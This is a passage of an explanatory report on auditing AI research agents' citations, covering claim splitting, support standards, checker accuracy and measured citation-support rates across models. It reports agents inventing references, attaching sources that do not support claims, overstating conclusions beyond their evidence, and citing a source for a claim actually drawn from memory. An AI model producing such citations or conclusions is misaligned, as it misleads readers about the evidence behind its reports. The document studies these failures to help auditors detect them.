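Splitting shows which part of a sentence is wrong, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested this on claims from Wikipedia, using balanced accuracy (the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims). FActScore's splitting method raised the score of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

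Their explanation is a trade-off:

change in accuracy = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A(parts) and A(whole) are the checker's accuracy on the simpler claims and on the original text. E is the error added by splitting the text and searching for evidence for every part, and e is the error from a single search. With invented values of 10% for E and 2% for e, a weak checker that improves from 60% to 80% on the simpler claims gains about 13 points overall (0.80 × 0.90 − 0.60 × 0.98). A strong checker that improves from 90% to 94% loses nearly 4 points.

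Splitting can help more when a passage is complex. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had a model split each into a fixed number of claims. Splitting a single sentence into nine claims lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence texts, splitting raised the score from 0.62 to a peak of 0.73 at six claims.

The evidence given for each part matters too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on rumours about breaking news. Splitting raised F1 from 0.564 to 0.627 when each part came with its own passage of evidence. When each part came with all the evidence for the whole claim, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In both cases, however, the model also received the correct verdict on each part. Without those verdicts, splitting with separate evidence for each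 part gave an F1 of 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting.

Today's checkers are much stronger than those in these studies, so by Hu and colleagues' reasoning they should gain less accuracy from splitting, which also costs more. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy at two to four times the cost. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences and fail a sentence if any part fails. For an audit, a sensible compromise is to split where the evidence changes. The example would then become three claims, resting on the result files, the training logs and paper P respectively.

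### Claims with no citation, and claims with several

Many automatic checks skip uncited claims, which can make a report look better than it is. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) therefore uses two scores. "Citation faithfulness", where "faithfulness" just means support, is the share of cited claims that are supported. "Claim groundedness" is the share of all claims that are supported. If a report makes 100 claims, cites sources for 60 and has support for 48 of those, its citation faithfulness is 80% and its claim groundedness is 48%. Deleting a citation that doesn't support its claim raises the first score but not the second.

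Huang and colleagues exclude headings, plans, research questions, opinions and speculation because these need no citation. When any other sentence lacks a citation, *DEER* (2025) looks for an earlier one in the report that covers the same claim. *Nomad* (2026) gives an uncited claim a score of 0.3 instead of zero because a missing citation isn't a contradiction.

Some evidence supports that leniency. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced faulty sentences in reports from AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source deep research system, in which several agents pass notes to one that writes the report. The writing agent introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of its errors were claims not fully supported by anything it had received, and the rest were citation mistakes. Most of its faulty sentences therefore rested on something it had read, though often that was another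 agent's notes, which could be wrong. An auditor can list such claims as "no evidence given" and look for the evidence only where the claim matters.

A claim with several citations may need all of them. Suppose a report says that method A costs less to run than method B and cites one paper for each cost. Neither paper supports the claim alone, so a checker that judges each citation separately, like the one used by Onweller and colleagues, would fail both. *Dr.Credit* (2026) scores each source and then all of them together, giving 2 for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none. A plausible inference gets no credit. *CompareDR* (2026) also accepts joint evidence but doesn't let the checker fill in missing premises. If the two papers measured cost on different hardware, the comparison still lacks support.

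### Conclusions the agent drew itself

Splitting works worst on an agent's own conclusions, because the parts can all be supported even when the whole is not. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) describe a report on three techniques for making language models cheaper to run. Each technique has evidence behind it. The report concluded that using all three "ensures" that very large models stay fast, but no source had tested them together. They call this unsupported composition, and also describe scope expansion, where a result from one setting becomes a general rule, and premature closure, where a report claims that a partial fix "fundamentally resolves" a problem.

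Their method checks each conclusion whole. One agent searches all the report's cited documents for evidence that supports the conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, the level the researchers call materially misleading. The range was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

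These rates may be too high. When two people scored 73 of the claims, the first agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two people gave the same score 58% of the time, so the line between a firm conclusion and an overstated one is partly subjective. The gap between Gemini and the GPT models is too large for such disagreement to explain easily.

### Choosing which claims to check

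Headline claims are the obvious place to start, because readers will remember and repeat them. The claims they depend on come next, and these may be buried in the report. For example, the 12% figure for method A means little if the agent tuned method A for a week and the baseline for an hour, so if an appendix says that both had the same tuning budget, that claim is worth checking. To find such claims, an auditor can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if a given statement were false.

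Huang and colleagues turn this question into a five-point scale, from "backbone claim" down to irrelevant. In their example quotas, 40% of checks go to the top level, 35% to the second, 20% to the third, 5% to the fourth and none to the last. Within each level, they favour claims an automatic checker has flagged as doubtful.

Sampling flagged claims more often finds more errors per hour, but the error rate in the sample isn't the report's error rate. Suppose a checker flags 40 of 200 claims, and 20 of the flagged claims and 4 of the others are unsupported. The report's error rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. If an auditor is three times as likely to draw each flagged claim as each unflagged one, about 23% of the sample will be unsupported.

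A simple random sample avoids this bias. If a share p of the claims is unsupported, the probability that n random checks all miss the unsupported claims is (1 − p)^n. With 5% unsupported, 20 checks have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks.

| Unsupported claims | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
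| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks a short report needs, because it ignores that the auditor won't draw the same claim twice. If 10 of 200 claims are unsupported, 51 checks are enough, rather than 59. The formula also holds only if the auditor never misjudges a claim. And 59 clean checks in one report are weak evidence about the agent's other reports, which may be on harder topics.

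Checking only the headline numbers can make a report look better supported than it is. Headline numbers are often the most reliable, because a scoring script prints them and the agent only has to copy them. The agent has to do more work to produce the comparisons and explanations around them. If all 10 headline claims in a 200-claim report are supported but 60 of the other 190 are not, a headline check gives a support rate of 100% and a full check gives 70%. At least one research agent's headline numbers have passed a check even though most of its numbers could not be traced to a run.

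With a budget of 80 checks, an auditor could check the 10 headline claims, the 10 claims they most depend on, and 60 chosen at random from the remainder, and report the results for each group separately. If all 60 random claims pass, the rate of unsupported claims in the remainder is probably below 5%. If the tuning claim fails, the 12% headline is in doubt even if all 60 pass.

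## Testing whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

In the report on method A, the claim that the standard baseline struggles with long documents rests on a citation to an earlier paper, P. An auditor can check a citation like this in five steps:

1. Resolve the reference by following its link or its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. If that fails, search for the title.
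2. Confirm that the title and authors match, because a working DOI can lead to a different paper.
3. Retrieve the full text, if possible in the version the agent read.
4. Find the passage that the claim could rest on, which may be in a table or an appendix.
5. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

If the cited document doesn't exist, the agent probably invented the reference. If it exists but the auditor can't open it, the claim is unchecked rather than unsupported. If the source contradicts the claim, the claim is probably wrong. If the source doesn't address the claim, the claim may still be true and only need a better citation.

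Automatic checkers often don't distinguish between the ways a source can fail to support a claim. *MiniCheck* has only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, because contradictions were rare in its test data. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) told their judges to give a score of 0 whether the page contradicted the facts, left them out or made them impossible to verify.

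### Detecting invented references

*MuninAI* (2026) cites an estimate that preprints and journal articles from 2025 contain about 146,000 invented references. Li, Lin and Ma (2026) report in *Source or It Didn't Happen* that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, listed more than 600 submissions for rejection without review because of fabricated references.

Li and colleagues built a system, CiteTracer, that automates the first two steps. It splits each reference into fields such as title, authors, venue and year. It then searches references it has already verified, follows any link, queries eight scholarly sources and searches the web, stopping as soon as it can confirm the reference. Ordinary code handles harmless differences such as capital letters and known abbreviations, and language models assess the rest. CiteTracer labels a reference "hallucinated" if the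 evidence conflicts with a field or no evidence turns up. It labels a reference "potential" if a person should check it, for example because it gives "Kate" for "Katherine", cites a blog post that no scholarly index lists, or includes a page number that no database records.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references and collected the other 467 from actual manuscripts. They tested their own system, which works much like CiteTracer but has no "potential" verdict, along with general language models and GPTZero, a commercial detector.

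| Test set | Detector | Fakes caught | Real references flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, altered references | Their own system | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, manuscripts | Their own system | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| | GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Li and colleagues, altered references | CiteTracer | 99.8% | 3.3% |
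| | GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 5.9% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the first set but nearly half of those in the second. Shi and colleagues describe the models' relative behaviour as consistent between the two sets, but their statistical test shows only that GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both. They also found that general models don't reliably search the web even when told to, so the scores partly measure whether a model searched at all. A current model that has to search would probably do better.

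CiteTracer also checked 957 references that conference organisers had already flagged as fabricated. It marked 929 as hallucinated and the other 28 as potential. The set contained no real references, so this test could not measure false alarms.

CiteTracer's biggest lead over GPT-5.5 was on potential references, where it classified all 271 correctly and GPT-5.5 classified 78 correctly. Part of that lead comes from how the test labels references. Li and colleagues made 180 of the 271 by adding an invented detail, such as a page number, that no database could confirm or refute. GPT-5.5 called most of the 271 hallucinated, which the test counts as an error, although "hallucinated" is a fair description of an invented page number.

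Both benchmarks count a real paper cited with the wrong year as a fake. An auditor should list such errors separately from nonexistent papers, because a wrong year doesn't remove the evidence for the claim. A person should confirm each flag before accusing anyone. If one reference in a hundred were fake, and the system built by Shi and colleagues performed as it did on manuscripts, only about one flag in six would be correct.

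### The standard for support

Once the auditor has the right document, the usual standard for support is the "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues. They call the full standard "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence s meets it under four conditions:

- The system supplies s together with P, which is one or more identified parts of a body of sources.
- A reader can tell from the context what s means.
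- Rewritten to make sense alone, s is a statement and not, for example, a question.
- An ordinary listener would agree with "According to P, s", using the rewritten s and the time at which the system produced it.

Human graders apply the standard in two stages. They first see the sentence without the source and decide whether its meaning is clear. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source here, because graders who can see it may fill the gaps in a vague sentence themselves. The graders then see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the sentence. A sentence fails if its wording is misleading, it lacks context, or it slightly changes a detail. Five people judged each sentence, and the majority decided.

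The standard allows inference, but people can disagree about how much. In one example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To judge the statement supported, the listener has to add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

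### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this standard into two scores for a benchmark called ALCE, and later studies still use them. Let C be the set of sources that a claim s cites. Let φ(C, s) be 1 if those sources together support s, and 0 if they don't. Then:

- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and otherwise 0.
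- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c can't support the claim alone, and the other citations support it without c.
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0.

Citation recall is the average of recall(s) over all claims, and citation precision is the average of precision(c) over all citations.

Suppose the background section of the report on method A makes five claims with seven citations, to papers P to V.

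| Claim | Cites | What the papers contain | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard baseline struggles with long documents | P | P shows this | 1 | P |
| Method B costs less to run than method C | Q, R | Q gives B's cost and R gives C's, on the same hardware | 1 | Q, R |
| Method B works on news and legal texts | S, T | S tests both, T tests only news | 1 | S |
| Method B saves memory and energy | U, V | U shows the memory saving, V measures neither | 0 | None |
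| Most laboratories now use method B | None | | 0 | None |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Citation precision is 4/7, or 57%. Some studies, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two into citation F1, their harmonic mean. Here it is 2 × 0.600 × 0.571 / (0.600 + 0.571), or 59%.

Paper T gets no credit because S is enough without it, although a reader might find T useful. Gao and colleagues' human graders were more lenient, and counted a citation that supported only part of a claim if the citations together fully supported it. Under that rule T counts, and precision rises to 5/7, or 71%. If each paper had to support the whole claim alone, only P and S would count, and precision would be 29%. If any partial support were enough, precision would be 86%.

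The choice of rule matters as much for real systems, so a citation precision figure means little without the rule used to calculate it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5's answers under ALCE's rule and a revised one. Precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3% under the revised rule, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%. A useless report can also score well. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly by copying out the top search result and citing it, so they also grade whether the answer is correct and fluent.

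### How automatic checkers decide

Calculating these scores for thousands of citations requires a program that computes φ. The oldest kind still in wide use is the entailment model, a language model trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another. The user chooses the cut-off. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, counts a claim as supported when the probability is at least 0.5. The program compares the claim with one stretch of the source at a time and keeps the highest score, so it can miss support spread over distant passages. Moving the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the scores but not the study's conclusions.

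Some later papers use the same names for different quantities. Chaganti defines citation precision as the share of cited papers that appear on a list of correct ones, whether or not they support the claims they are cited for.

*MiniCheck* is also a small model, but its developers trained it specifically to check claims, largely on synthetic examples. In one of their two methods, GPT-4 takes each fact in a claim and writes two sentences that establish it only together. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences and therefore supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence produces a similar document that doesn't support it. A model trained on such pairs learns that every fact in a claim needs support. In 2024 a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at about a four-hundredth of the cost. By default it checks each document separately, so it would reject the claim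 that method B costs less than method C unless the auditor combined papers Q and R into one text.

The third kind is an LLM judge, a general language model with written instructions. In the system built by Onweller and colleagues, a program tests whether the link works and fetches the page. A judge then decides whether the page is on the claim's topic and, separately, whether it supports the claim's facts. A judge can explain its verdict, but it costs more to run than a small checker and may give a different answer if run again.

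### How often the checkers agree with people

In 2023 the entailment model used by Gao and colleagues agreed with human graders on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Newer tests compare several checkers. *ThinknCheck* (2026) compares small ones on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets that began with *MiniCheck*. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein compare eight automatic scorers and an LLM judge on several other datasets. Leung and colleagues test eight LLM judges on a single long report with planted errors.

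In the table, AUROC is the chance that a checker scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on AUROC and 50% on balanced accuracy. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Labels | Size | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | People marked claims as supported or unsupported by a document, in 11 datasets | About 29,300 claims | Balanced accuracy: MiniCheck-7B 77.4%, ThinknCheck-1B 78.1% |
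| AttributionBench | People marked sentences as supported or unsupported by their cited evidence, in four datasets | 1,610 sentences | AUROC: entailment model 0.53 to 0.90, MiniCheck 0.58 to 0.88, Claude Opus 4.8 0.73 to 0.92 (on a sample) |
| HAGRID | The same, with short quotations as evidence | 2,150 sentences | AUROC: entailment model 0.80, MiniCheck 0.79 |
| VitaminC | People marked short, edited claims as supported or not | 4,000 claims | AUROC: entailment model 0.81, MiniCheck 0.81 |
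| Deep-Research Citation Benchmark | Six language models proposed labels, and a person reviewed them all | 624 claim-citation pairs | Eight LLM judges: F1 for supported citations 65% to 75%, kappa 0.58 to 0.70 |

Accuracy differs widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy within LLM-AggreFact ranges from 59.2% on one dataset to 88.0% on another. On scientific claims from SciFact, a separate dataset, *ThinknCheck* reports 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, which is no better than guessing, and 64.7% for its own model. On two sets of financial claims, *FISCAL* (2025) found that MiniCheck-7B was right 69.2% and 58.6% of the time. These are poor results for anyone who wants to audit technical reports with a small checker without adapting it first.

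It is also hard to predict which checker will do well. Of the eight scorers Ding and colleagues tested, the entailment model was the best on short factual answers, at 0.90, but close to guessing on long explanations, at 0.53. When they chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, it fell an average of 0.17 short of the best scorer for that dataset. It is therefore safer to label a small sample by hand and test the checkers on that. Their LLM judge always did better than guessing, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

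An overall score also hides which mistakes a checker makes, a problem raised in *GauntletScore* (2026). Suppose a report has 180 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, and two checkers each have a balanced accuracy of 75%. The first accepts 95% of the supported claims and catches 55% of the unsupported ones, so it finds 11 of the 20 unsupported claims and raises 9 false alarms. The second accepts 70% and catches 80%, so it finds 16 and raises 54 false alarms.

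LLM judges seem to reject many valid citations. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges, which rejected the large majority of planted errors but also between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The differences between the judges' F1 scores on support were too small to distinguish from chance, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Only 18.4% of the claim-citation pairs in the test were supported, even though the researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, so many of the original citations must have been poor too. The test may favour some judges, since two of the eight also helped to produce the labels.

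Human labels can also be unreliable. When Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 sentences, the two models' labels agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with human labels (about 0.47). The models may make the same mistakes, or some of the human labels may be wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which. Onweller and colleagues cite a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking of checkers.

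### A source on the right topic may not support the claim

Many search tools find sources by similarity. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts about the same things get similar lists. In an example from Rasheed and colleagues, a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention X and Y, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails, or study something else. An agent that cites whatever its search returned will therefore usually have a source on the right topic.

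How well a similarity score tests support depends on the dataset. On the long explanations where the entailment model failed, Ding and colleagues got their best result, 0.91, from BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in wording and meaning. On VitaminC, where a claim may differ from its evidence by a small edit, BERTScore reached only 0.60. Similarity probably works when unsupported claims differ greatly from their sources, but not when the only difference is one important word.

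Leung and colleagues planted a claim that describes the Taylor series as a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook that defines Taylor series as infinite sums. The citation is relevant but doesn't support the claim. Across their benchmark, 79.3% of the citations were relevant. Onweller and colleagues also found, in reports without planted errors, that agents' citations were relevant much more often than they were supportive. An auditor can reasonably use similarity to find the passage to read, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

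### Hard cases

Sometimes a source supports only part of a sentence. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a summary of a broadcast interview. The summary says that experts disagree with some airlines' claim that they can't control things such as the weather and labour disputes. In the interview, the expert accepts the point about the weather and disagrees only about labour. The sentence fails under AIS, which requires the source to support all of it. Such cases are hard to judge. Leung and colleagues used models to label their benchmark, and in 29% of the decisions on which the models disagreed, at least one gave a half mark. An auditor can keep the strict verdict and also record which part failed, so that the agent or its user can correct the sentence without discarding it.

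A claim may also go further than its source. If a paper reports that a method cut error by 12% on two of five datasets, the agent might write only that the method "cuts error by 12%". The topic and number match, but the claim fails under AIS because it omits context. Leung and colleagues tested the judges with 19 kinds of planted error, including exaggeration and overgeneralisation. The judges rejected nearly all the claims that reversed the source's meaning. They did worst, at about 86%, on wrong attributions, understatements and claims that mixed true and false elements.

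A cited page can support a claim that it took from another source, even if that source doesn't. For example, *MuninAI* takes its figure of about 146,000 invented references from a separate audit. A citation to *MuninAI* for that figure would pass even if the audit gave a different one. For claims that the conclusion depends on, the auditor should trace the citations back to the original measurement.

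Web pages can be blocked or change after the agent reads them. Onweller and colleagues count a page behind a paywall as a failed link, even though the source exists. Leung and colleagues pass any link that returns the standard code for success, but a page can return that code and show only a login form. Because AIS judges a statement relative to a time, a later edit to the page shouldn't count against the agent. The auditor needs the copy that the agent saw or an archived one from about the same date, and should mark the claim as unchecked if neither is available. Even when the page is available, the relevance judge used by Onweller and colleagues receives only the first 5,000 characters, so it could miss a result near the end of a long paper.

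Evidence in tables and figures is hard to check because most checkers read only text. A number in a table means little without its row, column and caption. When Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to tables, they showed graders the whole table with its title and surrounding text, and highlighted the relevant cells. Figures are harder because a program that extracts only a page's text loses the curve and keeps at most the labels. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), people graded 80 answers that four models gave to questions about videos, and all four models scored far from perfect on attributing their statements to the right evidence. If a claim rests on a figure, the auditor should look at the figure or ask for the data behind it.

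## How often the citations of research agents hold up

Onweller and colleagues used their citation checker to compare 14 language models. Each model, acting as a deep research agent with web search, wrote cited reports on questions from two public collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The researchers calibrated the LLM judge that decides whether a source supports a claim by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

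In the table, "completed" is the share of questions on which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Completed | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
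| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
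| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Citations from the commercial models nearly always lead to a working page on the right topic, but for most of these models, the page fails to support the claim 40% to 60% of the time. Newer models aren't always better at this, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

The support figures may well be too low. The judge failed any citation it was uncertain about, and Leung and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to reject many valid citations. If the judge here rejected 30% of the valid citations and accepted 10% of the invalid ones, a model with 73% valid citations would score 54%, about what Opus 4.6 scored.

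The samples may also be smaller than they look. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but completion rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with that number. All the rates are possible with 30 questions, and if that was the number used, the figures for Pixtral Large come from five reports.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches. The relevance of the cited pages stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell.

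| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 42%, is the average of the two falls of 62 and 22 percentage points. The paper explains the fall as information overload, meaning that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to credit a claim to the wrong source.

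Overload is a plausible explanation, but on its own it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.4's score hardly changed between 10 and 100 calls and then halved. An agent with two searches may also write a shorter report with simpler claims. The checker also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report with longer passages between citations will score worse even if the agent understood its sources equally well.

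*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a longer search can come with better citations. It tested GPT-5 in two modes. In ordinary web search, 31.4% of the citations supported their statements, compared with 79.1% in deep research mode, which listed more sources per answer. The two modes probably differ in much more than the number of searches, so this result doesn't refute the overload explanation.

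How much of each source a model is given may matter more than how many sources it has. Chaganti gave a small model either the first 400 or the first 1,500 characters of each source. With the longer excerpts, the share of cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58% when the model used sources it had retrieved, and from 37% to 58% when it used papers that human authors had cited on the same question. If an agent can read only a fixed amount of text, adding sources leaves less room for each, which could explain the decline Onweller and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large model.

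Chaganti also shows that support can't be the only measure, because an agent can cite accurately yet miss most of the literature. With 1,500 characters per source, the model working from retrieved sources still cited only about 40% of the papers that the human authors had used.

### Which component introduces the error

Many deep research systems consist of several agents. Searchers extract or summarise pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and a lead agent assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors through three open-source systems of this kind, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compare a sentence only with what the agent that wrote it had received:

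1. An LLM judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent has hallucinated.
2. The judge removes the passages that had no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. The judge looks at the sentence's own citations. The agent may have given none, or left out some that the sentence needs.

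The trace of a faulty sentence in the final report starts with the agent that wrote it. If that agent passes the check, the trace moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and so on until it reaches an error or an original web page.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of sampled outputs with a mistake** | | | |
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
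| Summaries of one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Lead agent's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Final report** | | | |
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the lead agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents rarely make mistakes when they handle one page at a time. Mistakes become common when they combine several pages.

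AI-Q's lead agent makes fewer mistakes per sentence than its researcher agents, yet most of the errors in the final report are traced to it. This is partly because the lead agent uses only some of the researchers' notes, so many of their mistakes never reach the report. It is also because the trace works backward from the report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If a researcher garbled a fact and the lead agent then dropped the citation for it, only the lead agent's error counts.

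The systems also fail in different ways. Nearly all the mistakes by MS-Agent's lead agent concern the citations themselves, and its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the final reports are hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model matters more than the arrangement of agents. They haven't tested this by running the same system with different models.

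Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to improve its citation recall, which was originally 64.5%. Recall was 69.7% when the lead agent received extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes, and 69.6% when it was told not to use uncited information. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the gains are uncertain. The tracing method is also imperfect, since it chose the same error label as human annotators for only 76% of the 50 sentences tested.

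### Earlier and newer measurements

In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues tested commercial deep research products on 303 questions, including 168 debate questions and 135 from experts in various fields. An LLM judge compared every statement with every source the product listed, making about 80,000 comparisons.

| Deep research product | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
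|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

These figures should be treated with some caution. The judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62 on 100 comparisons. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about six citations, so 58% accuracy implies three or four accurate citations per report, but according to the last column, they averaged less than one supported statement. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

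*BizSage* (2026) looked for invented references in 20 literature surveys from each of several research agents. The study checked every citation against Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and had people review the entries that didn't match. The paper's own system invented none of its 894 references. Among its competitors, InternAgent-1.5 invented five references, EvoScientist invented two, and the others cited nothing. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, a problem that checking only whether references exist would miss.

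Language models asked for references without searching do much worse than research agents. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on a citation. For agents that search before they cite, the main problem now seems to be real sources that don't support the claim, rather than made-up sources.

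Citation scores for the newest models are scarce. Singha Roy and colleagues report the closest figures, for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but these concern the agents' own conclusions, which are harder to get right than single cited facts.

### Why the figures can't be lined up

GPT-5 scored 79.1% in *DeepTRACE*, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the test by Onweller and colleagues. The tests differed too much for these scores to show that OpenAI's models got much worse at citing. *DeepTRACE* tested OpenAI's finished product, while Onweller and colleagues put the model into an agent of their own. The questions, judges and scoring rules also differed.

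| Study | What the score counts | Pages the checker can't open | Claims without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a claim and a citation | Fail the link test | Ignored unless a later citation covers them |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations | Excluded, about 15% of links | Count only in a separate score |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Don't arise, because the judge uses the copy saved during the run | Count as failures |
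| Chaganti | Claims with a citation | Don't arise, because the sources are a fixed collection | Count only in a separate score |

These rules can change a score more than switching to a better model would. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 60 fully support their claims, 15 support part of the claim, 10 give no support and 15 lead to pages that won't open. If the pages that won't open count as failures, the score is 60%. Excluding them raises it to 71% (60 of 85), and accepting partial support as well raises it to 88% (75 of 85). *CompareDR* avoids some of this by having its judge report "partial" and "insufficient material" as separate verdicts.

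Even the same system, measured by the same method, can score differently on different sets of questions. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7% on the 20 questions that Hirsch and colleagues used to trace errors and 64.5% on the 50 they used to test the fixes. Comparisons within a study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

### Whether the agent used the source

All these measurements check whether a citation supports its claim, but a citation can do that and still mislead readers about where the claim came from. Suppose an agent remembers from its training that the standard baseline struggles with long documents. It writes this down, then searches for a reference and finds paper P, which agrees. The citation passes every check for support, but the agent didn't get the claim from P.

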